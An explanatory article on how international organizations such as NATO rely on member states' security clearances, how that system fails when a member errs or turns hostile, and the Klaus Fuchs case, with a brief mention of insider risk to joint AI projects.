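# National security clearances in international organizations, and what happens when a member state turns hostile

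## What a security clearance is and why international organizations borrow it

A security clearance is a government's finding, after an investigation, that it can trust a person with classified information up to a stated level. Classified information is material, such as war plans or the workings of a cipher, that a government restricts because its disclosure would damage national security. Most governments sort it into levels, such as Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, by how much damage they expect disclosure to cause. The investigation, called vetting, covers a person's identity, police and security records, finances and contacts, and includes interviews at the higher levels.

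International organizations also hold secrets. NATO, the military alliance of European and North American states, has defence plans, and the European Union and the bodies that inspect nuclear and chemical sites have sensitive files. None of them has national police records or a domestic security service, so they mostly borrow clearances by asking each staff member's own government, the home state, to do the vetting and accepting its answer. This works as long as every government wants to keep the common secrets. But a government can make a mistake or turn against its partners, leaving the organization with clearances that rest on that government's word. Proposed joint AI projects, in which several states would together fund, govern and staff the development of advanced artificial intelligence, face the same problem. One disloyal employee could copy the model weights, the numbers that make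 up a trained AI model, and anyone who obtained the copy would have the model itself.

### What vetting examines, and who holds the records

NATO's *Directive on Personnel Security* (2020) lists fourteen matters for governments to weigh. The list begins with espionage, sabotage and terrorism, and association with people who engage in them. It also includes criminal convictions, lies on the security questionnaire, alcohol and drug abuse, conduct that would expose a person to blackmail, serious debt, unexplained wealth, and relatives through whom a foreign intelligence service could apply pressure. Most of these are weaknesses that others could exploit in an otherwise loyal person, and few prove disloyalty. NATO therefore lets a government clear someone with debts or a vulnerable spouse if nothing else puts the person's loyalty in doubt.

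Many different people and organizations hold the evidence on these matters. The UK government's *National security vetting* (2024) lists the checks for each level, and the table below groups them by who holds the record. The lowest level is the Baseline Standard, a screening of all government staff that does not count as a clearance. Above it, in ascending order, are the Counter Terrorist Check, the Security Check (for regular access to Secret material) and Developed Vetting (for regular access to Top Secret material).

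| Evidence | Who holds it | Lowest British level that routinely calls for it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity, right to work, past jobs | The applicant and former employers | Baseline Standard |
| Recent convictions | Police | Baseline Standard |
| Old convictions that the law otherwise treats as "spent" | Police | Counter Terrorist Check |
| Personnel files, staff reports, sick leave | The employing department or company | Counter Terrorist Check |
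| Security Service (MI5) files | The Security Service | Counter Terrorist Check |
| Credit history | Credit reference agencies | Security Check |
| Assets, debts, income and spending, including a partner's | The applicant and partner | Enhanced Security Check |
| Accounts of character from referees | People who know the applicant | Developed Vetting |

The British list does not mention tax offices, though they hold records of declared income, the natural test of unexplained wealth. In the United States, *Executive Order 12968* (1995), the presidential order on access to classified information, allows investigators to ask the Treasury to search its databases of reported currency transactions, foreign bank accounts and suspected money laundering. Everyone with access must also consent in advance to the inspection of their bank, credit and travel records. Investigators may use that consent when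 they have grounds to suspect a leak to a foreign power, when the person has excessive debt or unexplained wealth, or when the person could have passed on secrets that have gone missing.

An international organization can obtain very little of this information by itself. The European Central Bank runs its own clearance scheme for people who work in its buildings, described in the ECB's *Introduction to Security Clearance*, an older, undated text. A recruit fills in a declaration about convictions, pending criminal cases and bankruptcy. For the more sensitive zones, the recruit must also obtain and pay for a criminal-record certificate from an authority in the country of residence. A panel of bank officials reviews any awkward answer and may ask the issuing authority whether the certificate is genuine. The certificate is the only evidence that does not rely on the recruit's word, and it comes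 from a state. Even so, someone whom a security service has suspected for years but no court has convicted would have a clean certificate.

Governments have legal powers to investigate people that international organizations lack. They hold police and security files, and banks and credit agencies disclose their records under national law. A government's access is more limited when a citizen has lived abroad. NATO expects the government to fill any gaps by other means, such as asking the governments of the countries where the person lived or worked to run checks.

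### Three things that come with a clearance

An international organization that accepts a government's security clearance relies on that government's finding about the person's past, the person's continuing duty to report changes in their circumstances, and the threat of prosecution at home. All three depend on the issuing government's goodwill.

A clearance is only as reliable as the investigation behind it, and the organization that accepts the clearance cannot assess that investigation. When the European Defence Agency, an EU body, employs someone who will handle secrets, it receives the level and validity of the person's clearance, as the EDPS, the EU's data protection supervisor, noted in reviewing the arrangement. A government that had investigated carelessly, or was withholding something it knew, could send the same confirmation.

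The finding also goes out of date as a person's circumstances change, and Britain may leave up to seven years between reviews of a Developed Vetting clearance and ten for a Security Check. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), a paper that applies lessons from vetting people to AI systems, reports that most known insiders turned harmful after they joined. Paul Martin used to run the British government's centre for protective security. The reported proportion may be too high, because a count of known cases leaves out anyone who was never caught, and trained infiltrators are good at avoiding detection. Still, a check at hiring cannot detect a grievance or gambling debt that develops later.

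Clearance holders therefore have a duty to report, and governments practice aftercare, which means watching for changes in a person's conduct or circumstances after granting the clearance. In the United States, the Security Executive Agent, who sets clearance policy for the whole executive branch, has since 2017 required people with access to classified information to submit private foreign travel plans for approval and to report close ties with foreigners. At the Top Secret level they must also report foreign bank accounts and property, a marriage or a new cohabitant, and any unusual gain of $10,000 or more. Clearance holders must also report colleagues for such things as heavy drinking or unexplained wealth. In Britain, UK Security Vetting's *United Kingdom Security Vetting* directs clearance holders to a form called an Aftercare Incident Report.

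When a cleared person works for an international organization, monitoring is divided between the organization, which sees the employee every day, and the home state, which has the police files and intelligence reports. NATO requires the employing body to pass its concerns to the home state, which alone decides whether the clearance stands. The home state is less certain to share what it knows with the organization. American rules require an agency to share adverse information, meaning facts that cast doubt on a cleared person's loyalty or reliability, with any other US executive branch agency that has a direct interest in the person, but this duty does not cover international organizations. A NATO government must tell the employing body at once when it suspends or revokes a clearance, but this duty begins only once the government has decided, and it can delay the decision.

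National clearances are also backed by the threat of punishment. Staff who handle NATO secrets acknowledge in writing that they understand the possible consequences under their own national law if they disclose them, whether deliberately or through negligence. A member state may give alliance secrets to a citizen of a non-member who serves in its armed forces only if, among other conditions, it has enough control and jurisdiction over that person to take legal action. An organization can bar employees from classified material and end their contracts, but it cannot imprison them. If they go home to a government that welcomes what they took, no other country could easily imprison them either.

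### What the organization decides for itself

A person with a clearance still needs the organization's permission to see particular information, and the choice to grant it is called an access decision. The usual test is need-to-know, the rule that a cleared person sees only what the job requires. Executive Order 12968 makes whoever holds a document partly responsible for controlling access to it. Before handing it over, that person must check that the recipient is eligible and needs the information, and must challenge requests that look unfounded. The European Union's *Personnel Security* rules formally separate the national clearance from the institution's own authorisation, which comes second.

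An international organization can show a cleared person less than the clearance would allow, or withdraw access altogether, but it cannot examine the grounds for the clearance itself. According to the European Parliament's *EP - Personal Security Clearance*, a handling instruction for its staff, the Parliament carries out no investigation of its own. If a national authority returns a negative opinion, the Parliament may ask for clarification, but it must refuse access if the authority confirms the opinion.

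### Why governments keep the power to themselves

Member states could in principle open their files to a common vetting office, but they have several reasons not to, the most obvious being privacy law. Vetting intrudes on other people as well as the applicant. The UK government's *HMG Personnel Security Controls* (2018) warns applicants that they may have to supply information about a partner, family members and other third parties. National law makes this tolerable by limiting who may ask, requiring consent and giving the applicant somewhere to complain. The British guide lists judicial review and the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance, among the routes of challenge. Unless the states wrote new protections, most of the existing ones would not apply to a foreign or international office that received the same file.

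Security services also have sources to protect. If a file records that an applicant met a foreign intelligence officer in a particular café, anyone who reads it learns that the service was watching the café or had an informant in the officer's agency. A government can refuse the clearance without explaining why. To let an international office weigh the evidence, it would have to show the file to officials from other countries, some of whose governments might be the subject of the file.

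The remaining reason is that clearances give governments a say over who serves in international organizations. Under the section of the US Code headed *Procedures*, the test is whether access is "clearly consistent with the national security interests of the United States", not whether the person is trustworthy in general. A clearance therefore reflects the issuing state's interests, and an organization that borrows one assumes that its own interests coincide with them. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5210.60* (2005), an American office tracks and adjudicates the investigations of US citizens whom NATO itself has hired. An employee cannot avoid the home state's decision by moving abroad, since according to Public Services and Procurement Canada's archived manual *Security requirements for the North Atlantic Treaty Organization*, only an ally's own authorities may grant its national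 a NATO clearance, however long the person has lived in Canada.

Courts rarely interfere with this discretion, at least in the United States. In *Navy v. Egan*, the Supreme Court affirmed the President's authority to grant and revoke clearances, and Open Casebook, an online collection of legal teaching texts, describes judicial oversight as limited. This discretion protects sources, but it also allows a government to revoke the clearances of officials it merely dislikes.

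### Five ways a borrowed clearance can fail

- The home state makes a mistake. It looks in good faith and clears someone it should have refused, because the damaging record was missing or the investigators misread it.
- A spy penetrates the clearance office. The government still means well, but the person who handles its files, and perhaps its partners' warnings, works for somebody else.
- The government withdraws clearances for political reasons. Here the error runs the other way: the organization loses trustworthy people, and it can no longer tell whether a withdrawal is a security warning or a purge.
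- The state leaves the organization. Its nationals may still hold posts and will certainly still remember what they have read, while the government that was supposed to watch and punish them no longer owes its former partners anything.
- The state stays and works against its partners. Every clearance it has issued remains valid on paper, and it goes on receiving secrets and filling posts.

Here, defection strictly means that a member state leaves the organization, or stays while working against the other members. It never refers to an individual who changes sides. The other failures are included for comparison. A government that has made a mistake, or has found a spy in its clearance office, usually wants what its partners want, and once it learns the truth it can revoke the clearance, warn the others and prosecute. A government that purges its own officials is misusing clearances, but it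 may have no wish to give away the common secrets. These cases show how much damage the system suffers while the home state is still broadly on the same side. Any further damage when a member defects comes from losing the only party that could have corrected the error.

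## NATO's rules and the power they leave with the home state

Every NATO government vets its own nationals under common, binding rules. The current rules are in the eighth revision of NATO's directive on personnel security, which the alliance's Security Committee approved in November 2020. Every member government has a seat on the committee. The directive sets a minimum standard for the investigation and divides later decisions between the home state and the NATO body where the person works, which may be a headquarters, a military command or an agency. This division matters little while the two trust each other.

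### From the job to the first classified document

Managers at the NATO body first decide which posts need a clearance, and at what level. NATO has four levels of classified information. For the lowest, NATO Restricted, a person needs only a briefing, a recorded acknowledgement of the rules and a need-to-know. The other three require a clearance. They are NATO Confidential, NATO Secret and Cosmic Top Secret, the highest level.

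The NATO body then asks the candidate's national security authority, the office in each state that grants, renews and withdraws clearances, to confirm that the candidate holds the required clearance. If the candidate does not, the authority investigates. For NATO Confidential and NATO Secret, the investigation must cover at least the last five years, or the period since the candidate turned 18 if that is shorter. The candidate fills in a questionnaire, and the authority verifies the candidate's identity and nationality and searches security and criminal records.

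For Cosmic Top Secret, the enquiries must cover the past ten years, or seven if the authority also interviews the candidate and people who can give an unbiased account of the candidate's loyalty and reliability. The authority must also look into finances, education, employment and military service. These enquiries are optional for lower clearances, so allies may differ on whether they examine a candidate's debts before granting a Secret clearance.

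A clearance can last ten years at the two lower levels and seven at the highest. Near its expiry, a Secret clearance may be based on an investigation that ended ten years earlier and covered only the five years before that.

The NATO body receives a one-page confirmation of the clearance. It gives the person's name, date and place of birth and nationality, the government that granted the clearance, the highest level it covers and its expiry date. Apart from a line for remarks, it has no space for the investigators' findings. It goes through official channels, and the person may carry it only in exceptional circumstances. In Britain, according to United Kingdom Security Vetting's *International Personnel Security Clearances*, requests go through an online portal, and anyone who needs a Cosmic Top Secret certificate must also send an email.

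Once the home state has confirmed the clearance, the head of the NATO body can authorise access. The security staff brief the newcomer, who acknowledges the rules in writing. If the person starts work more than twelve months after a new clearance was issued, or returns after a gap of twelve months, the NATO body must ask the home state to confirm the clearance again.

### Renewal

To renew a clearance under NATO's directive, the staff member completes a new questionnaire, and the employing body compares the answers with its own security and personnel records. It sends the questionnaire and the results to the home state, along with details of the person's security record in the job. The home state must then ask the host state, where the NATO body is located, and any other ally where the person has lived to search their records. For Cosmic Top Secret, the home state may also interview the staff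 member, and if it needs a more detailed investigation, it should speak to at least two people who know them.

These outside checks matter because a person who has worked abroad for years leaves few records at home. The directive advises governments to consider the more detailed investigation when someone is due for a second renewal and has not moved back.

Clearance renewals often run late, and the NATO body has three ways to keep a person working after the old clearance expires, all of which require an answer from the home state. It can ask the home state to extend the old clearance or to issue a temporary one, if that state's law permits. It can also continue the person's access at its own risk and review the decision every six months, but only if the home state has confirmed that the renewal is still under way.

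### Who can refuse and who can insist

The table sets out who decides at each stage, with the paragraphs of the 2020 directive that govern it.

| Matter | Home state | NATO body | Paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granting a clearance | Investigates and decides | Supplies relevant information | 14, 15 |
| Access to particular information | No part in the decision | Decides | 15, 17 |
| Conduct at work | Receives reports of concerns | Watches and reports | 38 |
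| Adverse information | Decides whether the clearance stands | Reports what it knows | 31, 38 |
| Suspension or revocation | Decides and must give notice at once | Must end access | 32 |
| Renewal | Decides | Sends its records on the person | 27, 28 |
| Emergency access without a clearance | Consent not required | May authorise it in writing | 47 |

The directive gives the NATO body the power to stop a cleared person's access only by implication. It makes the head of the body responsible for authorising access and for evaluating whether staff remain eligible, and managers responsible for applying need-to-know. NATO's older rulebook, *Security within the North Atlantic Treaty Organization*, which dates from 1955 and survives in an edition with amendments up to 1974, is more direct. Under it, nobody has a right to classified information by virtue of rank, appointment or clearance alone. Anyone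 with Cosmic Top Secret access had to be on a list of names, and the command removed the name when the person's duties no longer required access.

Ordinary access therefore requires the agreement of both the command and the home state, and either can end it alone. A command can immediately stop giving documents to an officer it distrusts, even if the home state has cleared that officer. But if the home state withdraws an officer's clearance, the command must exclude the officer, even one it trusts, and has no right to see the reasons or to appeal.

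The directive has exceptions for urgent needs, and in some of them the NATO body relies mainly on its own judgement. The body may let someone see specific documents one level above their clearance for up to six months, if an officer of at least one-star rank or a civilian equivalent approves. It may let an interpreter without the right clearance, even one from outside the alliance, work on particular Cosmic Top Secret material if the job demands a native speaker. In war, in a period of mounting international tension, or in a peacetime emergency, the head of the body may give access to a person who lacks the required clearance, if the access is absolutely necessary and there is no reasonable doubt about the person's loyalty.

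### Where the division came from

The allies settled on this arrangement within six years of founding the alliance. In December 1949 the Standing Group, a military committee of American, British and French officers, proposed a common security system, and the member governments approved it the next month. The chiefs of staff of the founding members signed an accompanying agreement, except in Iceland, which had no chief of staff. As summarised in NATO's *Security Documents, 1952-1958*, a guide to the alliance's archives, the agreement committed each country to keep the classification that another had given to a document, to safeguard the contents, and not to pass them to other nations without the originator's consent. Each government was to carry out these promises at home.

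In 1952 the allies added a Security Committee of national representatives and a small Security Bureau to examine how the system worked. The bureau's first head was J. Brunet, an assistant commissioner of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. The committee took up the clearance of NATO's own international staff in 1954. The next year the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's governing body, adopted thoroughly revised rules, which took effect on 2 April 1955. According to NATO's archive guide, the Council recorded that one paragraph about the bureau did not imply any executive or other authority within national systems.

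Under the 1974 edition of NATO's rules, each nation clears its own nationals, whether they work at home or at a NATO command, and the department or command that employs a person authorises their access. The 2020 directive keeps this division. A treaty the allies signed in 1997, replacing a 1950 agreement, also commits each party to ensure that its own nationals have clearances before they take up duties involving information classified Confidential or above.

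The United States applied the same principle in other alliances. The Department of Defense's *Security Clearance Program for U.S. Citizens* (1990) replaced a 1972 directive on Americans who worked directly for NATO and two other Cold War alliances, the South-East Asia Treaty Organization and the Central Treaty Organization.

The older rules required more of the home state in one respect. Under the 1974 edition, if a government learned something about one of its nationals at a NATO command and judged that it affected the alliance's security, it had to either withdraw the clearance or tell the command's security authority what it had learned, as far as national security permitted. The 2020 directive requires governments to report only changes to the clearance itself.

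The NATO Office of Security, part of the alliance's headquarters staff, now does the Security Bureau's work. In the 1950s the bureau's inspectors visited the main registries, the offices in each country that log and store NATO documents, while national authorities inspected the smaller ones and reported the results. Today the office also receives periodic records of people whom NATO bodies have admitted on a temporary clearance, on a provisional appointment or as uncleared interpreters, so it can see where the alliance has relaxed its rules. It does not vet anyone, and NATO's directive gives it no power to overturn a national decision on a clearance.

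### What happens to these rules when the home state is hostile

The fourteen criteria that governments weigh before granting a clearance include association with the intelligence services of foreign nations that may threaten the alliance, and vulnerability to pressure from such services. The officer's home state applies this test. A government that has begun to work against its partners would not consider its own intelligence service foreign, and the test makes an exception for contacts that are part of official duty. An officer who spies on NATO for that government would therefore pass. The government could also apply another criterion, membership of an organization that seeks to overthrow the government of a member state, to officers who oppose its actions.

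The rules on reporting would cause trouble sooner. Suppose the security staff of a NATO command notice a colonel copying files unrelated to the colonel's job. The directive requires the command to report its concern to the authority in the colonel's home government that issued the clearance, and names no other recipient. If the colonel is copying the files for that government, it learns from the report that the command is watching. If the colonel is loyal but has gambling debts, a hostile government could use the report for blackmail. Even a friendly government's office may be the wrong recipient, as Estonia's was while Herman Simm, a Russian spy, ran it.

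Renewing a clearance would give the home state even more information, because the employing body sends it a new questionnaire and its own account of the person's security record. A hostile state's intelligence service could use these documents to help identify which of the state's nationals at a command had become careless or isolated.

If the home state were hostile, the outside checks would probably not take place. The directive requires a host-state check for every renewal, but the host state searches its records only when the home state asks. If Belgium held a file on a colonel's meetings with a foreign intelligence officer, a hostile home state could break the rule and renew the clearance without asking, and the standard confirmation form would not show the omission. The directive neither forbids nor requires Belgium to warn the command directly, and Belgian law may allow it to. The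 older rules said that an ally with information about another member's national should advise the nation concerned, which here would be the hostile government.

Loyal staff would lose their clearances whenever their government chose, as happened to Turkish officers posted to NATO after the failed coup of 2016. A government that wanted to avoid the attention a revocation draws could leave a renewal request unanswered.

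Clearances matter least for the people at the top of a hostile government. National law determines whether ministers, members of parliament and judges can see NATO secrets, and the directive requires only that they be briefed and have a need-to-know. A hostile prime minister might therefore see the alliance's plans without holding a clearance that other members could question.

### An arrest at NATO's military headquarters

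In July 2026 Belgian authorities arrested a suspected spy, a Canadian woman working as an intern at Supreme Headquarters Allied Powers Europe (SHAPE), near Mons, which plans and runs NATO's military operations. SHAPE's own security services noticed her and reported her to the intelligence service of Belgium, the host state, according to Reuters' *Canadian intern at NATO military HQ arrested in Belgium on spying charge*, which draws on a statement by Belgian federal prosecutors. Investigators then searched her home and workplace. The searches took place on Thursday 23 July and the arrest the next day, according to CityNews' *Reports claim Canadian intern arrested for spying at NATO military headquarters* (2026).

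The prosecutors suspect her of spying for a third country and of belonging to a criminal organization, but have named neither. No court has convicted her. A SHAPE spokesperson told reporters there was no sign of any effect on the alliance's readiness, command arrangements or current work. On 25 July the prosecutors said they would not comment further during the investigation.

The press reports do not give her clearance level or describe what information she could access. She may have had no clearance at all, since NATO Restricted information does not require one. The reports also do not mention whether SHAPE informed Canada as well, which would have been the authority to notify if she held a Canadian clearance.

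The case nonetheless shows a second way to raise an alarm, besides the one in the personnel directive. Although the home state is responsible for the clearance, Belgian police can investigate espionage on Belgian soil, and they can search homes and make arrests, which no NATO body can do. This route would remain open if the home state were hostile. However, it leads to a criminal investigation, and many security concerns fall well short of a crime. Debts, unexplained absences or an undeclared friendship would justify a closer look at a clearance, but seldom an arrest.

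### No procedure for a member that turns hostile

The directive has no clause for a member government that works against the others. It distinguishes only between NATO and non-NATO nations, and a hostile member is still a NATO nation. For most cases involving outsiders, it refers to a separate part of the alliance's general security policy, C-M(2002)49. Older rules mentioned hostile states, but as outsiders. The 1974 edition called for close scrutiny of anyone with connections to nationals of Communist countries and required staff to get permission before travelling to those countries. NATO's 1980 amendments refer to a list of countries with special security risks.

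The North Atlantic Treaty lets a member leave one year after giving notice, but contains no procedure for expelling or suspending one. The general law of treaties may offer a substitute. If a state materially breaches a multilateral treaty, the other parties may suspend the treaty in their relations with that state if they all agree. NATO has 32 members, and any one sympathetic to the hostile state could block suspension, which the allies have never tried. Until they suspended the treaty, the hostile state's authority would go on issuing confirmations that other members' commands were supposed to accept.

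NATO has more influence over a country before it joins, while the other members can still make admission depend on its laws. Roberts (2002), in *NATO, Secrecy, and the Right to Information*, describes how NATO told candidates in 1999 that they would need sufficient safeguards for the alliance's most sensitive information. Governments in central and eastern Europe hurried to pass secrecy laws before the Prague summit of November 2002, which was to decide on enlargement. In Romania, an intelligence officer confronted a Senate committee over the classified information bill and cited signals he had received from Brussels that morning.

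The allies' remaining option is to share less. The 1974 rules let recipients circulate a member's classified information throughout the alliance without consulting that member, provided each reader had a need-to-know. The originator chose the first recipients of a document classified Confidential or above, and they could pass it on to others on the same terms. A government that doubts an ally therefore protects its secrets best by not contributing them, and several allies withheld information from Portugal in this way in 1974 and 1975.

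### An invented officer, 2024 to 2031

In a hypothetical case, a colonel from a NATO member state works at a command in Belgium. She is seconded, meaning her government has lent her to the alliance but remains her employer. Her national security authority cleared her to Cosmic Top Secret on 15 January 2024, and the clearance runs for the full seven years, to 15 January 2031. On 1 March 2027 her government starts passing NATO secrets to an adversary while remaining in the alliance. The other members find out, but nobody knows whether the colonel sides with her government or with the alliance.

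On the first day, her clearance is still valid, because nothing in NATO's directive ends a clearance when the issuing government changes its policy. Her commander can still end her access at once by moving her to other duties and taking her off the list of people who see Cosmic Top Secret documents, and he does not have to accuse her of anything. He cannot have another country examine her clearance and decide whether it should stand. If he has a specific concern about her, the directive requires him to report it to her government, so he would probably ask his superiors for permission to take it to Belgian intelligence instead.

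The home government of a staff member at a NATO command can revoke her clearance, after which the commander must exclude her from classified material, or it can order her home. Either step might mean that she is loyal to the alliance, or that her government is bringing home an agent at risk of discovery. Belgium, as the host country, can search its own files and open an investigation if it suspects a crime. The other allies can ask the command to keep their most sensitive material away from her, or they can stop sending it.

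On 1 September 2027 the colonel's clearance still has more than three years to run, and the directive sets no date for reviewing it again. Its six-month reviews apply only to people whose clearance has expired while a renewal is in progress. If the commander left the colonel's access in place in March and she is working for her government, she has had six more months to read classified material.

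If she is loyal, her government may have revoked her clearance by now. The commander could then try to grant her emergency access. The situation would very likely count as a period of mounting international tension, and the directive sets no time limit on such access. But he would need to have no reasonable doubt about her loyalty, and the best evidence is in the files of a government he cannot trust. He would have to rely on what colleagues had seen of her, the command's computer logs, and whatever Belgium and other allies could find. For Cosmic Top Secret, the directive also restricts emergency access, whenever possible, to people already authorised to see NATO Secret or their own country's top secrets, and she may have lost both authorisations. The directive does not settle whether emergency access can override a revocation, since another clause requires the employing body to exclude anyone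 whose clearance the home state has withdrawn.

She might find another sponsor. The directive lets a national security authority investigate non-nationals within its jurisdiction if its own law allows, but the directive's only example is in the rules for industrial contractors. Governments may read this provision narrowly, as Public Services and Procurement Canada did in its manual. She would be in a better position if she were also a citizen of an ally that its partners still trusted. That government could vet her as its own citizen, although it too would lack the records from her home country.

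Some months before the expiry date of 15 January 2031, the command has to decide whether to start the renewal. To start it, the command must send her government her new questionnaire and its own record of her conduct since 2024. If she is loyal, her government can refuse the renewal or ignore the request. The commander may continue her access after that date only if her government confirms that the renewal is in progress, so without that confirmation she loses access on 15 January unless he authorises it as an emergency. If she is a spy, her government can skip the required request to Belgium and renew the clearance anyway. The new confirmation can run until January 2038, but it would not oblige the commander to give her any documents.

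## Klaus Fuchs and A. Q. Khan: two joint technology projects that trusted a partner's check

A borrowed clearance can also fail when the government behind it is loyal to its partners but makes a mistake. During the Second World War, Britain vouched for Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, when it sent him to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. He was already passing secrets to the Soviet Union. In the 1970s, a Dutch laboratory employed A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, on centrifuge technology that the Netherlands was developing with Britain and West Germany. He later ran the Pakistani programme that enriched uranium for nuclear weapons. Britain and the Netherlands each lost their own secrets as well as their partners'.

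### What Britain knew about Fuchs

Fuchs joined the Communist Party as a student in Germany. He fled to Britain in 1933 and took doctorates at Bristol and Edinburgh. In 1940, when the government interned most German nationals, it held him on the Isle of Man and then in Canada. By 1941 he was free, and Rudolf Peierls, another German-born physicist, wanted him to work at Birmingham University on Tube Alloys, Britain's secret bomb programme.

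MI5, the domestic security service, asked the chief constable whether Fuchs had come to notice for his political activities or associates. According to BBC News, the chief constable replied that he had not, adding that Peierls vouched for Fuchs and that Fuchs claimed only a "passive" interest in politics. MI5 was checking for trouble already on record in Britain, where Fuchs had lived quietly among physicists, but his political record was in Germany.

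The British government did have one report from there. The Gestapo, the Nazi secret police, had named Fuchs as a communist, and London knew of this by 1941 but had no way to check it, according to *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a study by the staff of the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The prime minister, Clement Attlee, told the House of Commons in March 1950 that the Gestapo in those days accused everybody of being a communist, and that inquiries had found no support for the charge. The study also quotes at length a different account by the writer Rebecca West, who wrote that at the outbreak of war a tribunal for enemy aliens had accepted Fuchs's party membership as proof that he was anti-Nazi. If she was right, one British office had accepted as fact what another thought it could not verify. Neither account settles the matter, because the quoted passage cites no document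 and Attlee was defending his security services against a hostile press.

*'What did you do to them Klaus?'* (Kassimeris and Price, 2023), based on MI5's declassified files, found that Fuchs received his clearance despite MI5's concerns. It also found that a significant number of scientists with communist sympathies were cleared during the war because winning it came first, and would have been refused in peacetime. Peierls recalled that officials first told him to tell Fuchs as little as possible, and that a full clearance followed "in due course", before Fuchs started work in May 1941. The historical blog Coldspur's *The Mysterious Affair at Peierls (Part 2)* quotes this account but doubts that Peierls was candid about how well he knew Fuchs beforehand.

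Fuchs probably was not yet a spy when he got that clearance. MI5's *Klaus Fuchs*, a short history on the service's website, dates his first approach to Soviet intelligence to late 1941, after Germany invaded the Soviet Union. The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs, atom spy*, the catalogue entry for his file, puts it in 1942. From then until he left for America in December 1943, he met Soviet agents every two or three months. When Britain vouched for him to the Americans, it relied on a clearance that was more than two years old, and by then he was spying for the Soviets.

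### The assurance to the Manhattan Project

Britain, the United States and Canada agreed at Quebec in 1943 to work as partners on atomic energy. The agreement did not cover security clearances, so the agencies concerned had to work out their own arrangement. According to an FBI summary of the case, the British Supply Mission in North America assured General Leslie Groves, the American officer in command of the Manhattan Project, that British security had cleared every member of the British team before it sailed. On the day Fuchs's arrest became public, Groves also said that the British government had vouched for Fuchs's loyalty, as it had for the rest of the mission.

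Groves's staff did not ask what evidence lay behind the assurance because, according to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, Britain was a sovereign nation. The Americans therefore did not learn of MI5's doubts, which were the most useful information it had. An American officer who read that the Gestapo had called Fuchs a communist, and that nobody could say whether it was true, might still have let him into the project, but perhaps not into every part of it.

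The Americans also had no second check on Fuchs. Under an agreement of April 1943, the FBI left investigations of anyone on the bomb project to the Army unless military intelligence asked for help. When the FBI asked about the British team, the Army supplied Fuchs's name on 28 March 1944, and in August it reported his transfer to the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. The Army never requested an investigation of him or any other member of the mission. In February 1950, a senator said that the FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, had testified that the project had not notified him at the time, according to a press dispatch on Papers Past, *British Atomic Scientist Is Said To Have Given Russia Highly Secret Information*. However, the FBI's own summary shows that it had Fuchs's name within four months of his arrival.

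Other pressures had the same effect. The project had to hire tens of thousands of people quickly. The Soviet Union was an ally, and much of the security effort went into keeping out agents of Germany, Italy and Japan. The Army also had to hide the project's existence, so its security staff had to cover a workforce of about 200,000, although only a few hundred people knew enough to do great harm.

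By 1947 the war was over, the Soviet Union was a rival, and the new civilian Atomic Energy Commission had taken over the American atomic programme under a law that required FBI investigations of people with access to its secrets. Fuchs returned to the United States that November for a conference on which wartime information to declassify. The British Commonwealth Scientific Office in Washington asked for his clearance on 22 October, and the commission's general manager granted it on 7 November without referring the name to the FBI. The FBI could recall no case in which the commission had asked it to investigate a British or Canadian scientist. When questioned in February 1950, the general manager said the commission accepted British and Canadian clearances just as those countries accepted American ones.

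### How much he saw

The Manhattan Project tried to limit what its British partners could see. British visitors to its laboratories at Columbia University in New York carried passes that named the people they could meet, the subjects they could discuss and the dates. Fuchs worked there on gaseous diffusion, a method that forces uranium gas through porous barriers to separate out uranium-235, the lighter form that fuels a bomb. Karl Cohen, who directed the theoretical work at Columbia, later explained that the passes achieved little because Fuchs had to calculate how fluctuations would affect the plant's output, and every part of that problem depended on details of the plant's construction. Fuchs therefore had a legitimate need for nearly all of those details. On 22 December 1943, within about two weeks of his arrival, he attended a meeting chaired by Groves that reviewed the design of the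 whole plant.

Manson Benedict, an engineer on the same project, judged in 1951 that the British calculations had helped but that none had been vital to the plant's success. The Americans had shown Fuchs their only lasting production method for uranium-235 in return for help they could have done without. This was a poor exchange even on what they knew then, though Benedict was writing after Fuchs's arrest, when that was easy to see. The case for letting the British in was stronger at Los Alamos, where American scientists were almost unanimous that the project could not have produced the bomb in time without its British and Canadian members. According to J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's wartime director, the British mission there had access to all information and reports, including those on parts of the work in which it had no role.

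Fuchs passed on what he learned about gaseous diffusion, the bomb designs and, after 1946, the British atomic laboratory at Harwell, where he ran theoretical physics. Groves and Oppenheimer each estimated that Fuchs alone sped up the Soviet programme by about a year. The Joint Committee's staff estimated at least 18 months for four people together: Fuchs; Allan Nunn May, a British physicist who gave a Soviet officer uranium samples in Canada; Bruno Pontecorvo, an Italian-born physicist from the Canadian project who fled to the Soviet Union in 1950; and David Greenglass, an American machinist at Los Alamos. These are guesses by people who could not see the Soviet programme, and nobody has proved that Pontecorvo spied before he fled.

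### Discovery, confession and the wait for an interview

No security check caught Fuchs. Henry Arnold, the security officer at Harwell, told MI5 of his suspicions in late 1946. MI5 watched Fuchs for several months from January 1947 but saw nothing, because he had temporarily stopped meeting his Soviet handlers. The evidence came from American code-breakers, who had begun to read wartime Soviet telegrams and found traces of a source with the code name Rest. They showed the material to British intelligence in April 1949. On 29 August the Atomic Energy Commission sent the FBI a technical paper with the name K. Fuchs on it, which matched one that Rest had handed over in June 1944.

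MI5 tapped the telephones and opened the mail of both Fuchs and Peierls, then settled on Fuchs. Harwell promoted him to keep him from suspecting anything. When questioned, he at first denied everything. By chance, his questioners already had an opening, because he had told the authorities that his father was moving to the Soviet zone of Germany. He confessed at the start of 1950 and described keeping his friendships and his spying in separate compartments of his mind, which he called "controlled schizophrenia". The prosecution needed the confession because it could not reveal the intercepted telegrams in court. On 1 March, after a 90-minute trial, a judge sentenced him to 14 years, the maximum.

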